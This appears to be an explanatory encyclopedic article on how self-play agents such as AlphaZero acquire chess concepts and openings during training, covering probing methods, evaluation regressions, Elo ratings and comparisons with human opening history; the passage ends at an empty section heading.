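# The order in which self-play and reinforcement learning agents acquire concepts and strategies

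## How self-play agents learn and how the order of learning is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting, observing the results and receiving a numerical reward. In self-play, the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it can learn a game without a human teacher or records of human games. These agents tend to gain some skills well before others. Researchers have tracked this order in chess, Go, Hex, hide-and-seek, capture the flag and StarCraft, and in crafting games where an agent gathers materials and makes tools.

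The order of acquisition is the sequence in which skills or concepts pass a stated threshold during training. It might result from the game, the learning method or chance. Most of the evidence comes from one to four training runs per system, so conclusions depend heavily on how researchers measured the order in each case.

### A small example

Noughts and crosses can illustrate the basic terms, as it does in *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games. The board position is the state, a move is an action, and the reward, which comes only at the end, is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives a probability for each possible action. Its value function estimates how well the game will turn out from the current state.

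Suppose X holds the top-left and top-middle squares, O holds the centre and the bottom-right corner, and it is X's turn. Five squares are empty. An untrained policy might give each of them a probability of one fifth, while a good policy gives nearly all the probability to the top-right square, which wins at once. The value of the position depends on which policy the players follow. If both sides fill squares at random, the five squares can fill in 120 orders. X wins in 80 of these, O wins in 28, and 12 are draws, so the value for X is (80 − 28)/120, or about 0.43. If X always completes a line when it can, the value is 1. The values that a value function has to learn therefore keep changing for as long as the policy keeps improving.

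Self-play makes the learning target move even more, because the opponent improves too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that when several agents learn together, the environment appears to each agent to keep changing. Some systems train a group of learners instead of one. In population-based training, for example, altered copies of strong agents replace weak ones.

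### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a training loop built around a single neural network:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The output p is a list of move probabilities, called the prior because the network produces it before any lookahead. The output v is the network's value estimate, its prediction of the final result.

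Tree search means looking ahead through possible continuations before moving. AlphaZero's version, Monte Carlo tree search, runs 800 simulations for each move in training. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly chooses the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus. The bonus grows with the move's prior and shrinks as the search visits the move more often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the averages for the moves that led there. The search mostly follows the prior at first and the average values later.

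The visit counts then become a new set of move probabilities, π. If the prior gave a move 10%, but the positions after it kept evaluating well and 600 of the 800 simulations went there, the move has 75% in π. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which describes AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because its probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the raw network's.

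The program plays both sides of a game by choosing moves from π, and the rules supply the result z (+1, 0 or −1). Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the prior towards the search probabilities, so that the network comes to suggest at once what previously took 800 simulations to find. The third keeps the parameters small. One such update is a training step, and in AlphaZero each step uses 4,096 positions.

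The updated network then plays the next games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to beat the current best by a margin of 55% over 400 games before it could generate data. AlphaZero dropped this requirement and uses the latest parameters. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained the system on chess to study how it learns. They drew training positions from a store of the most recent million. Every 1,000 steps, they began using the updated network to play games and saved a copy of it, called a checkpoint. Nearly everything known about the order of learning comes from comparing checkpoints.

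In the self-play loop, the agent's own skill determines what data it sees next, and this matters more for the order of learning than any detail of the loop. A program trained on a fixed collection of expert games sees the same positions throughout training, whereas a self-play agent starts with games between two untrained players and sees well-played positions only once it plays well. Plaat describes the result as a curriculum that runs from easy to hard without anyone having to design it, with an opponent that is always exactly as skilled as the learner. Researchers use the term "autocurriculum" when competing agents create a sequence of challenges for each other by improving.

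Noughts and crosses shows how this could lead an agent to learn skills in a particular order. Suppose four squares are empty, it is O's turn, and O has no winning move. X may have a single threat (one line that needs one more mark) or a double threat (two such lines). If O moves at random, it blocks a single threat one time in four, so X wins on its next move 75% of the time with a single threat and 100% of the time with a double threat. If O always blocks, X wins on its next move 0% of the time with a single threat and 100% of the time with a double threat. In self-play the agent is its own opponent, so the reward for learning double threats is modest until the agent has learned to block.

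Self-play depends on chance as well as the agent's skill, because the designers deliberately add randomness in two ways that McGrath and colleagues describe. For the first thirty plies (single moves by either side), the program samples its move in proportion to the search visits instead of always choosing the most-visited one. It also mixes random noise into the prior with a weight of 25%, so that the search sometimes tries moves the network rates as poor. The network's parameters also start at random values. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, so runs that differ only in their seeds differ only by chance. Training again with another seed is the obvious way to test whether an order of learning was an accident, but it takes a lot of computing for systems of this size. AlphaZero's original runs used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate the games.

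### Dating a skill

The most direct method is to count behaviours. A researcher picks something visible, such as an opening move or the use of a tool, and records how often it occurs at each point in training. Researchers also use these counts to recognise phases, which are stretches of training in which the agent keeps to one kind of behaviour, between faster changes. A behaviour can be dated by when it first occurs or by when it is most frequent, and the two dates can be far apart. For corner sequences in Go, Silver and colleagues recorded when each sequence first occurred in self-play, and separately picked out sequences that were at some stage the most frequent of all. A player that moves at random will eventually produce almost any short sequence, so a first occurrence may be a lucky accident, while a peak in frequency shows a preference. An agent can also drop a preferred behaviour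 when it finds something better, so a low count late in training does not necessarily mean that it has lost the skill.

The measured order of learning also depends on whether the search is running. After 800 simulations, AlphaZero may play a move to which its network alone assigns little probability. McGrath and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the network's prior move probabilities directly on a chosen set of positions. This shows when the network starts to favor particular moves, but leaves out what the search adds.

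Some knowledge never shows up as a single recognisable move. For this researchers use a probe, a simple model trained to read a chosen concept from a network's internal activity. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position: 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, say, or a score for how freely the pieces can move. They feed a large set of positions through a checkpoint, record the 16,384 activity values at the end of one layer, and fit a weighted sum of those values that predicts the concept as closely as possible. A penalty on the weights forces most of them to zero. This keeps the probe simple, so that it cannot work out the concept by itself from raw material. On positions held back from the fitting, its score is

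r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value of the concept, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts they rescale accuracy in the same spirit, so that guessing scores 0 and being right 75% of the time scores 0.5. Repeating this for every layer and many checkpoints gives a learning curve for each concept.

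Two precautions make the curves easier to trust. First, every checkpoint is tested on the same positions from human games. If the positions came from the agent's own games, a change in what it plays could be mistaken for a change in what it knows. Second, McGrath and colleagues fit probes to the raw board input and to random numbers. A probe can read some concepts, such as the number of pieces, directly from the input, so a high score on those concepts doesn't show that the agent has learned them. They use the random numbers to check that a probe can't fit just any data.

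A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. In noughts and crosses, a probe for X's double threats could do fairly well by counting the X's on the board, since a double threat needs at least three. Changing the network's internal activity and checking whether its play changes would better test whether it uses the information, although the change may push the network into a state that never arises in normal play. A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the information in a form too spread out for a simple probe to detect. McGrath and colleagues concede that there is "no clear line" between 0 and 1 at which a concept counts as present. They put more trust in sharp jumps in the score, which seems right, but this leaves no good way to date concepts whose scores rise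 slowly.

Researchers can also play checkpoints against each other and turn the results into an Elo rating, a strength score in which the difference between two players predicts the results between them. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the standard formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points about 76%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. (The AlphaZero preprint prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would make a 200-point lead worth only 62%. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives 75% for such a lead, in line with the standard form.)

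Ratings show when an agent became stronger, but not what it learned. Researchers can use a steep stretch of the rating curve to decide where to apply the other two methods. Silver and colleagues point out that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the rating scale compared with shogi or Go. Non-transitive games cause a more serious problem. In these games, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If three checkpoints form such a cycle and each beats the next by the same margin, they receive identical ratings, and the formula predicts even results for all three pairings although each is lopsided. Zhang and colleagues note that strategies can be put in a single ranking only if the game is transitive. In a non-transitive game, an agent can beat its predecessor every time and still be cycling through the same strategies.

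### Where the threshold sits

Behaviour counts and probe scores both produce curves over training, so deciding when an agent acquired a concept requires a threshold. The choice of threshold can reverse the order in which two concepts appear to be learned. The figures below are invented.

| Training step | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 2% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 62% | 50% |
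| 40,000 | 70% | 85% |
| 50,000 | 76% | 90% |
| 80,000 | 90% | 97% |

With a threshold of 50%, the agent acquires skill A at step 20,000 and skill B at step 30,000. With a threshold of 90%, it acquires B at step 50,000 and A at step 80,000. A starts early and improves slowly, while B starts late and improves fast. Their curves cross at about 66%, so A comes first at any threshold below that and B comes first at any threshold above it. If the curves never crossed, the order would be the same at every threshold. A claim about order is therefore safest when the curves don't cross or when the author shows them in full.

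Real learning curves may also have different scales. If the best probe for one concept never scores above 0.6, that concept never reaches a threshold of 0.9, however early the network learned it. A researcher can instead date each concept by when it reaches half of its own final score, but this measures something different and may give a different order. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, researchers also cannot order two skills that both appear between the same two checkpoints.

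### Same skills, same order, same timing

A paper that reports "consistent" learning across training runs may mean that the runs acquired the same skills, acquired them in the same order, or acquired them at the same steps. Suppose one run passes the threshold for skills A, B and C at steps 20,000, 30,000 and 60,000, and a second passes them at 40,000, 60,000 and 120,000. The two runs share the same skills and order but not the same timing, since the second took twice as long to reach each threshold. A third run that acquires A, then C, then B shares only the skills. Same timing implies same order, and same order implies same skills, but the reverse isn't true in either case. Two agents that finish training equally strong and with the same skills may therefore have learned them in a different order or at different times.

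Claims about timing also depend on whether training is measured in steps, games or hours. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps in both chess and Go, but chess took 9 hours and 44 million games, while Go took 34 hours and 21 million games. Within a single run, the choice of unit cannot change the order in which skills appear, because steps, games and hours all increase together. Across separate runs, or across different games such as chess and Go, two skills can appear at the same time in one unit and far apart in another.

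Agreement between runs is stronger evidence when it is less likely to happen by chance. Three skills can be learned in six orders. If all six were equally likely, two runs would agree one time in six, so their agreement would be weak evidence. With five skills, they would agree one time in 120. But the orders are seldom equally likely. In noughts and crosses, for example, an agent can hardly set up double threats before it can set up single ones. An environment's prerequisite structure is the set of facts about which skills are useless or impossible until others have been learned. If two runs agree only where the prerequisites fix the order, their agreement is evidence about the game but shows very little about how the agent learns.

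## Chess: which concepts AlphaZero learns first

The first chess concept AlphaZero learns is material, the combined worth of a side's pieces. Between about 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, material begins to predict the network's evaluation of positions. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) don't gain much weight until about 32,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues reported this order in their 2021 preprint and revised some of the dates in the 2022 journal version. The main results rest on two or three training runs, and some of the supporting evidence rests on one.

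### A grid of probes

The network trained for a million steps, slightly longer than the original AlphaZero. It has 20 blocks in a row, each counted as one layer. Each block performs a new computation, adds the result to the activity it received, and passes on the sum. In this computation, each square uses information only from the squares around it, so the network needs several layers to detect, for example, that a bishop in one corner attacks a piece in the opposite corner.

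McGrath and colleagues took 93 of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. Its evaluation function is a handwritten sum of separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space, passed pawns and other features. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves, most of them more specific, such as whether the player is in check, whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, and how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file.

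The test positions came from 100,000 human games. For concepts that take a range of values, the researchers trained each probe on 100,000 positions and scored it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for the rarest. They plot the scores for each concept on a grid of layers against training steps, which they call a what-when-where plot.

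Each grid also shows probe scores at step 0, when the network's parameters are random. This is a useful control because even an untrained network turns the board into many more numbers, and a probe might be able to predict a concept from them by luck. Probes for random targets scored about zero everywhere. However, early checkpoints have been trained only on games between very weak players, so some of their low scores may reflect how much human positions differ from those in their training games.

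### What the probes can read

For many concepts, probe scores stay low in every layer until around 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise quickly over the network's first layers and level off by about the tenth. Stockfish's total score for a position is typical. Probes predict it poorly early on, the probe score starts to climb after 16,000 steps, r² passes 0.75 by 64,000, and the curve flattens at 128,000. Because so many concepts become detectable in the same stretch of training, the probes alone provide little information about their order.

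Probe accuracy also varies between concepts for reasons unrelated to timing. Probes detect quite accurately whether a player can capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move. They are less accurate at predicting Stockfish's overall threat score, which depends on how heavily Stockfish weights each threat. The network may represent the same threats but weight them differently.

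McGrath and colleagues found a similar disagreement in the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to predict some of what comes next. An r² below 1 can therefore reflect a difference between the two programs rather than something the network has failed to learn.

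The probes scored poorly on some concepts at every checkpoint, and a disproportionate number of these concepts involve pawns. The penalty that keeps the probes simple may be the cause, since there are more pawns than any other type of piece and information about them may be spread over more of the network. The low scores are therefore not good evidence that AlphaZero learns pawn structure late or not at all.

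All 209 concepts are ones that people thought of, so the order McGrath and colleagues found covers only human concepts, and AlphaZero may have learned others at any point in training. The scores mostly level off halfway through the network, which suggests that the later layers either choose moves or compute something outside the list. As a first attempt to find what else the network computes, McGrath and colleagues broke each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns, without specifying in advance what to look for. Some patterns matched possible moves, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a further search, which used AlphaZero's training history to pick out complex positions and extracted new concepts from the network without human labels. The researchers checked that another AI agent could learn these concepts,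 then had four leading grandmasters study them.

### Which concepts the evaluation follows

A network can also contain a concept without using it. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured how often this misleads researchers. They retrained the small neural network that newer versions of Stockfish use to evaluate positions several times, each time leaving out all positions that showed a particular concept. Each retrained version played 9,000 games against the normal one, and they used the loss in Elo rating to measure the concept's importance.

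Leaving out positions where only one side had a pair of bishops lowered playing strength by 21.7 points, and doing the same for knights lowered it by 10.0, yet probes detected the two concepts about equally well. Across all six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss of strength was 0.69. This figure is rough because it comes from so few concepts, and removing positions may remove other knowledge too. But it suggests that a probe score is only a moderate guide to what a network relies on.

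Other work also suggests that probes can detect information that has little effect on a model's play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes could read an opponent's future moves from a chess network even where this information had no strong direct effect on its output. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies language models trained by reinforcement learning on a small board game. Probes distinguished impossible boards from legal ones perfectly, but the models still played ordinary moves on both. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) addresses this problem in Hex by adding test positions that the program can win only by using the concept being studied.

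McGrath and colleagues approached it by asking how well human concepts predict the network's value estimate. For each checkpoint they fitted the formula

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where v̂ is the predicted value, each c is the score of a concept in the position, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1, the same range as AlphaZero's own value estimate. The fit picks the weights that bring v̂ as close as possible to the network's estimate, on average, over 100,000 positions. A large weight means that the evaluation rises and falls with the concept.

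One version used only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens as concepts. Dividing each weight by the pawn weight gives a piece's value in pawns. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero's values had settled close to those textbooks usually give, which are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

The other version used six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. Imbalance is higher for good combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight. McGrath and colleagues divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. In an invented example, material has a weight of 0.8, king safety has a weight of 0.3, and b is zero. A player who is one standard deviation ahead in material and level in everything else gets a value of tanh(0.8), or about 0.66.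 If the same player's king is one standard deviation less safe than the opponent's, the value drops to tanh(0.5), or about 0.46. At a checkpoint where king safety still had a weight of zero, the less safe king would not change the value.

In the preprint, material starts to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 and beyond. Space emerges late and has a low weight, while imbalance hardly matters. The journal version adds error bars from three training runs, which change several of these timings. In that version, McGrath and colleagues found that the weights for material and space were both significantly different from zero by 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps, and much larger only from 32,000.

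Space is therefore among the earliest concepts if a concept counts as learned once its weight differs reliably from zero, and among the latest if the weight must be substantial. Material comes before king safety, threats and mobility by either standard, so that part of the order is the most secure. The order of those three is much less clear because their weights all grow in the same period.

The regression still shows only correlation. Concepts such as material and threats tend to be correlated with each other, so the fit can shift weight from one to the other without any change in how the network works. The regression also covers only the value estimate, and a concept could guide the choice of moves before it affects the evaluation.

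Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, offer an explanation for why material comes first, based on the first games of self-play. When both players move almost at random, the side with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to deliver checkmate by chance. Counting pieces then predicts the winner fairly well, even though neither player can plan an attack. An exposed king should matter little until the opponent knows how to attack it. Similarly, double threats in noughts and crosses become valuable only once the opponent can block single ones. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it in AlphaZero by changing the early games.

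### How the settings affect the dates

The step numbers come from one set of training settings. AlphaZero starts with a store of positions from random games, and training processes as many positions as the store holds in fewer than 250 steps. Using up the random games therefore does not fully explain why most concepts take so long to appear. By step 25,000, when AlphaZero begins to favour familiar openings, it has replaced its game-generating network 25 times. McGrath and colleagues expect that replacing the network more or less often would change when this preference appears. They did not test other settings, which had produced weaker players.

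The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network, fell to a tenth of its initial value at 100,000 steps and was cut again at 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000. Piece values settle and several probe scores flatten by 128,000 steps, shortly after the first cut, so smaller updates could partly explain why they level off. Material, king safety, threats and mobility all gain their weight before the first cut, so it doesn't affect the dates for those concepts.

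### Concepts that fade from later layers

In well-trained networks, the scores for threats, material and imbalance peak in an early layer and then fall sharply in later layers. For Stockfish's material score, this fall appears only after about 100,000 training steps. This seems odd at first, because material is the first concept that AlphaZero's evaluation follows.

One explanation is that the network uses these concepts as intermediate results. An early layer might compute which pieces are under attack, and a later one might use this to evaluate an exchange, after which the network no longer needs the list of attacks. Another is that the later layers keep the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. AlphaZero may also come to evaluate material differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's score includes adjustments that depend on the position, so a network could move away from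 that score and still represent which side has more pieces. The results for the simple piece count fit this explanation, because probes recovered the difference between the two sides better from later layers than from earlier ones.

Pálsson and Björnsson show that a falling probe score doesn't prove that a network has lost information about a concept. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild the position from them. As training went on, a linear probe became worse at reading from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt positions showed this more and more reliably. The information had to be in the 32 numbers, because the network had nothing else to rebuild the position from. A more complex probe, a small neural network, tracked the improvement better. The experiment was artificial, and AlphaZero's layers are far larger than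 32 numbers, but the same thing could happen in AlphaZero in a milder form.

Probing only the last layer would miss some concepts altogether, and probing only the final checkpoint might suggest that AlphaZero had never represented material the way Stockfish does. The layer where a probe detects a concept most accurately is a safer guide to when AlphaZero learned it.

### Kramnik's assessment

Probes and regressions can find only the concepts that researchers choose to test for. As a check, McGrath and colleagues asked Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, to describe how AlphaZero's play changed during training. They took four checkpoints from a single run, at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, and had each play 100 games against the next. Kramnik gave his opinion before he saw the other results.

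He found the first pairing the easiest to describe. At 16,000 steps, the network valued pieces only crudely. It misjudged material in complex positions, entered bad exchanges and lost. At 32,000 steps, it evaluated material soundly and won all 100 games.

Kramnik thought king safety was the main difference between the versions at 32,000 and 64,000 training steps. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. He also thought the later version was somewhat stronger in every respect. The earlier version won one game against the later one, drew 20 and lost 79.

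King safety came up again in the last pairing. The network at 128,000 steps was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted pieces that its opponent sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference in positional play and endgames. (The journal version gives the result as 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which adds up to only 80 games.)

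His account matches the regression well, with material learned first and king safety later. It is useful because he worked from whole games instead of a fixed list of concepts, and because the quantitative results could not have influenced him. But it is one expert's judgement of one run, and a strong player looking for differences between two opponents will tend to describe them in familiar human terms. A game also shows a weakness only when the opponent can exploit it. The version at 16,000 steps may have been just as bad at protecting its king, but it lost on material before this could matter.

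### Do tactics come before positional skill?

Kramnik also had the impression from watching the self-play games that AlphaZero learns tactics before positional play. Tactics are short forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate, while positional play means seeking advantages that may take many moves to have an effect.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that one reason is the depth of the search. Early in training, the prior spreads its probability over nearly all moves, so the search has to spread its simulations widely. If every position had 30 equally likely moves, there would be 930 positions within two plies, too many for 800 simulations to reach. If only three moves in each position were worth considering, there would be 363 positions within five plies. As the prior narrows, the same number of simulations reaches deeper, and AlphaZero can begin to judge plans that take longer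 to work.

To test the idea, Kramnik chose ten sharp, tactical openings and ten quiet, positional ones, all equal for both sides according to theory. Successive checkpoints played 100 games from each opening, at about one second per move. If tactical skill develops earlier or faster, one might expect the newer checkpoint to gain more in the tactical openings.

| Checkpoints | Openings | Newer one wins | Draws | Newer one loses | Elo gain |
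|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 v 32,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 v 32,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The gain was larger in the tactical openings both times, but only by 22 and 29 points. McGrath and colleagues call this "circumstantial evidence" and say earlier tactical learning is only one possible explanation. A rough calculation supports their caution. If all the games were independent, the standard error would be about 18 points for the first gap and 12 for the second, so the first could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because each set has only ten openings and games from the same opening tend to be similar.

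Draws complicate the comparison further. The positional openings produced many more of them, and draws pull the Elo difference towards zero. If only decisive games are counted, the result reverses, and the newer checkpoint has a larger advantage in the positional openings than in the tactical ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, it won about 20 games for each loss in the tactical openings and about 64 in the positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the figures were about 4 and 10. It isn't obvious which measure is better, so a conclusion that depends on the choice is weak.

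More fundamentally, a larger tactical gain in both intervals shows at most that tactical play was improving faster during that time. If tactics came first, positional gains should overtake tactical ones later, but the experiment stopped at 128,000 steps. The claim that tactics precede positional skill is therefore much less secure than the claim that material precedes king safety.

### Repeating the measurements

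McGrath and colleagues repeated all their probes on a second training run with a different random seed. They report "remarkable consistency" in how the concepts developed, with the same concepts becoming detectable in the same layers at about the same training steps. The main pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run. AlphaZero's preferred openings did differ between seeds, so this consistency was not inevitable.

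"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" compares the plots from two training runs by eye and gives no measure of agreement. Many concepts become readable from the network's activations around 32,000 training steps in both runs, so the runs could agree on that period but differ in the order within it. Both runs also used the same settings, so they cannot show whether the timing would change with different ones.

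Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, applied the same probing method to 12 checkpoints of a network with AlphaZero's design. The network came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project whose volunteers generate the self-play games on their own computers. They tested eight concepts and found a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results. The first concept the network represented strongly was whether the side to move was in check, followed soon afterwards by whether either queen was under threat. This is consistent with the finding that material comes first in AlphaZero, because that finding came from a regression showing which concepts the evaluation follows, while probes test which concepts can be read from the network. Being in check also restricts the legal moves, so a network that has to predict moves needs this information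 early. The timing of each concept can't be compared with AlphaZero's, because the number of games behind each checkpoint varies.

Their earlier study used smaller boards, on which they could train agents from scratch. On a 4-by-5 board, the agent first represented material advantage, then threats to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds of training, and threats of checkmate after about 50. It never represented check strongly, even though it learned to draw almost every game, which is the result with correct play. On a 6-by-6 board, probes could read material and threats of checkmate before training, probably because that network was larger and passed more of the raw board through its layers. The 6-by-6 agent also learned to detect check. Because the study used one agent for each board and the network designs differed, its results cannot separate the effect of the game from that of the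 network. They do suggest that the order in which concepts become readable depends on more than the basic rules of chess.

More recent research has mostly studied fully trained networks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) follows 93 Stockfish concepts from layer to layer, and *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 172 concepts, some modelled on those of McGrath and colleagues, to study how one network imitates players of different strengths. Neither paper tracks concepts over training. A network that imitates a weak player cannot stand in for an early checkpoint, because it has finished learning and reproduces human mistakes.

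*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tracks the move probabilities of a chess network throughout training. The network first learned to move its own pieces, then to find a single legal move, and then to give high probability to all the legal moves. This suggests that a network learns the rules before any strategic concepts. AlphaZero seems to go through a similar stage, since its network starts to concentrate probability on legal moves while it is still learning from the initial random games.

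Following a self-play program through training also now takes less computing power. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program trained with limited computing power for 408,500 steps, well past the 128,000 steps by which AlphaZero's piece values had settled. With runs of this size, researchers could probe many seeds and vary the settings, as they would need to do to reliably establish the order in which programs learn king safety, threats and mobility.

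## Chess openings: AlphaZero's runs against five centuries of human play

AlphaZero begins training with almost no preference among White's 20 possible first moves and ends up strongly favouring a few. Human openings seem to have become more varied over time, since most of the earliest recorded games begin with the same move and players later brought several others into regular use. McGrath and colleagues compared the two histories using three training runs of AlphaZero, and added a fourth when they studied one opening.

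Chess notation names a move by the piece and the square it moves to. Pawns have no letter, so 1. e4 means White starts by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares forward, and 1. d4 is the same move by the pawn in front of the queen. N stands for a knight and B for a bishop. Three dots mark a move by Black, as in 1...e5.

### Counting the first moves in use

The human games came from a large ChessBase database whose oldest game was played in Valencia in 1475. McGrath and colleagues used all 135 available games from before 1800, 1,175 from 1800 to 1850, and 9,615 from 1850 to 1900. From 1900 onwards they took roughly 10,000 games per decade. Up to 1970 they picked these at random from games of at least 20 moves, and after 1970 they took games by the highest-rated players. For AlphaZero, they read the network's prior in the starting position.

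They measured how widely the choices were spread with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of games, or the probability, that goes to move i. If every game starts with the same move, H is 0. If all 20 moves are equally likely, H is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power H converts the entropy into an effective number of moves, the number of equally likely moves that would give the same H. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) uses an equivalent conversion to count a network's serious candidate moves.

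| First moves | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero, first run, 1 million steps | 2.76 | 6.8 |
| AlphaZero, second run, 1 million steps | 2.81 | 7.0 |
| AlphaZero, third run, 1 million steps | 3.02 | 8.1 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

An entropy of 0.33 bits is very low, equivalent to players using only two first moves and choosing one of them 94% of the time. The dominant move in the early records is 1. e4. In the early 20th century 1. d4 became slightly more popular, and 1. c4 and 1. Nf3 became more common later.

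Entropy measures how many moves are in use but not which ones, and AlphaZero and human players agree more on which moves to play than the table suggests. In the original AlphaZero experiment, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered by itself all 12 of the most popular openings in an online database of human games, and played each of them frequently at some point in training. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a study of how Go openings evolved, cites the chess results of McGrath and colleagues as a case of convergence, with AlphaZero choosing the main human first moves in roughly the same proportions. The moves do match, but the proportions can't be very close if AlphaZero spreads its choices over about seven effective moves and top players over fewer than four.

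### How far the comparison holds

AlphaZero's choice of first move narrowed while human play widened, in large part because of where each history starts. An untrained network gives all 20 moves about the same probability, which is the maximum entropy, so any preference it learns must lower the entropy. The human records start close to the minimum, so their entropy had little room to fall. They also leave out the stage that would match AlphaZero's first games, because nobody wrote down the games of people who had just learned the rules. McGrath and colleagues raise this in the journal version of their study, where they say that the reason for the difference is unclear and that it could also reflect something fundamental about people and neural networks.

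AlphaZero's final figures are probably too high for a fair comparison with tournament play. The prior is trained on games with deliberate noise and sampled moves, so even poor first moves keep some probability. A player who chooses equally among four good first moves has an entropy of 2 bits. Spreading 10% of the probability evenly over the other 16 moves raises the entropy to 2.67 bits and the effective number of moves from 4 to 6.4. Such randomness could therefore explain much of the gap between AlphaZero and modern players, but not the fall from 4.32 bits, because it was present throughout training.

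*Diversifying AI* (2023) gives another reason to think the level depends partly on the settings. It describes a version of AlphaZero trained to play in several different ways. Across 3,233 known openings, this version found the widest variety of moves when it ran 400 simulations per move, the same number as in training.

The human sample has only 135 games for more than three centuries, and small samples tend to understate entropy. A standard correction adds (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of games and K is the number of different moves played. Even if players used all 20 first moves, the correction would add only 0.10 bits, leaving the early figure far below 1.87.

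A more serious problem is selection, because people recorded and kept only interesting games before the 1950s, according to *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016). If early writers liked the open, attacking games that often follow 1. e4, the records would exaggerate how often people played it. The sampling also changes over time, since the games from after 1970 come only from the strongest players. The same study found that the shares of the main first moves fluctuated between 1900 and 1960 and then became more stable, so the widening was not steady.

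AlphaZero's entropy is also for one network, while the human entropy pools many players. If half of all players always open with 1. e4 and the other half with 1. d4, the pooled entropy is 1 bit even though no player ever varies. A typical grandmaster may therefore have a narrower range than 3.7 effective moves.

Given these corrections, human players probably did come to use a wider range of openings, but how much wider is uncertain. AlphaZero's range certainly narrowed during training, which is unsurprising. We can learn more about how AlphaZero learns from when its range narrowed and which moves it kept playing.

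### The burst of opening discovery

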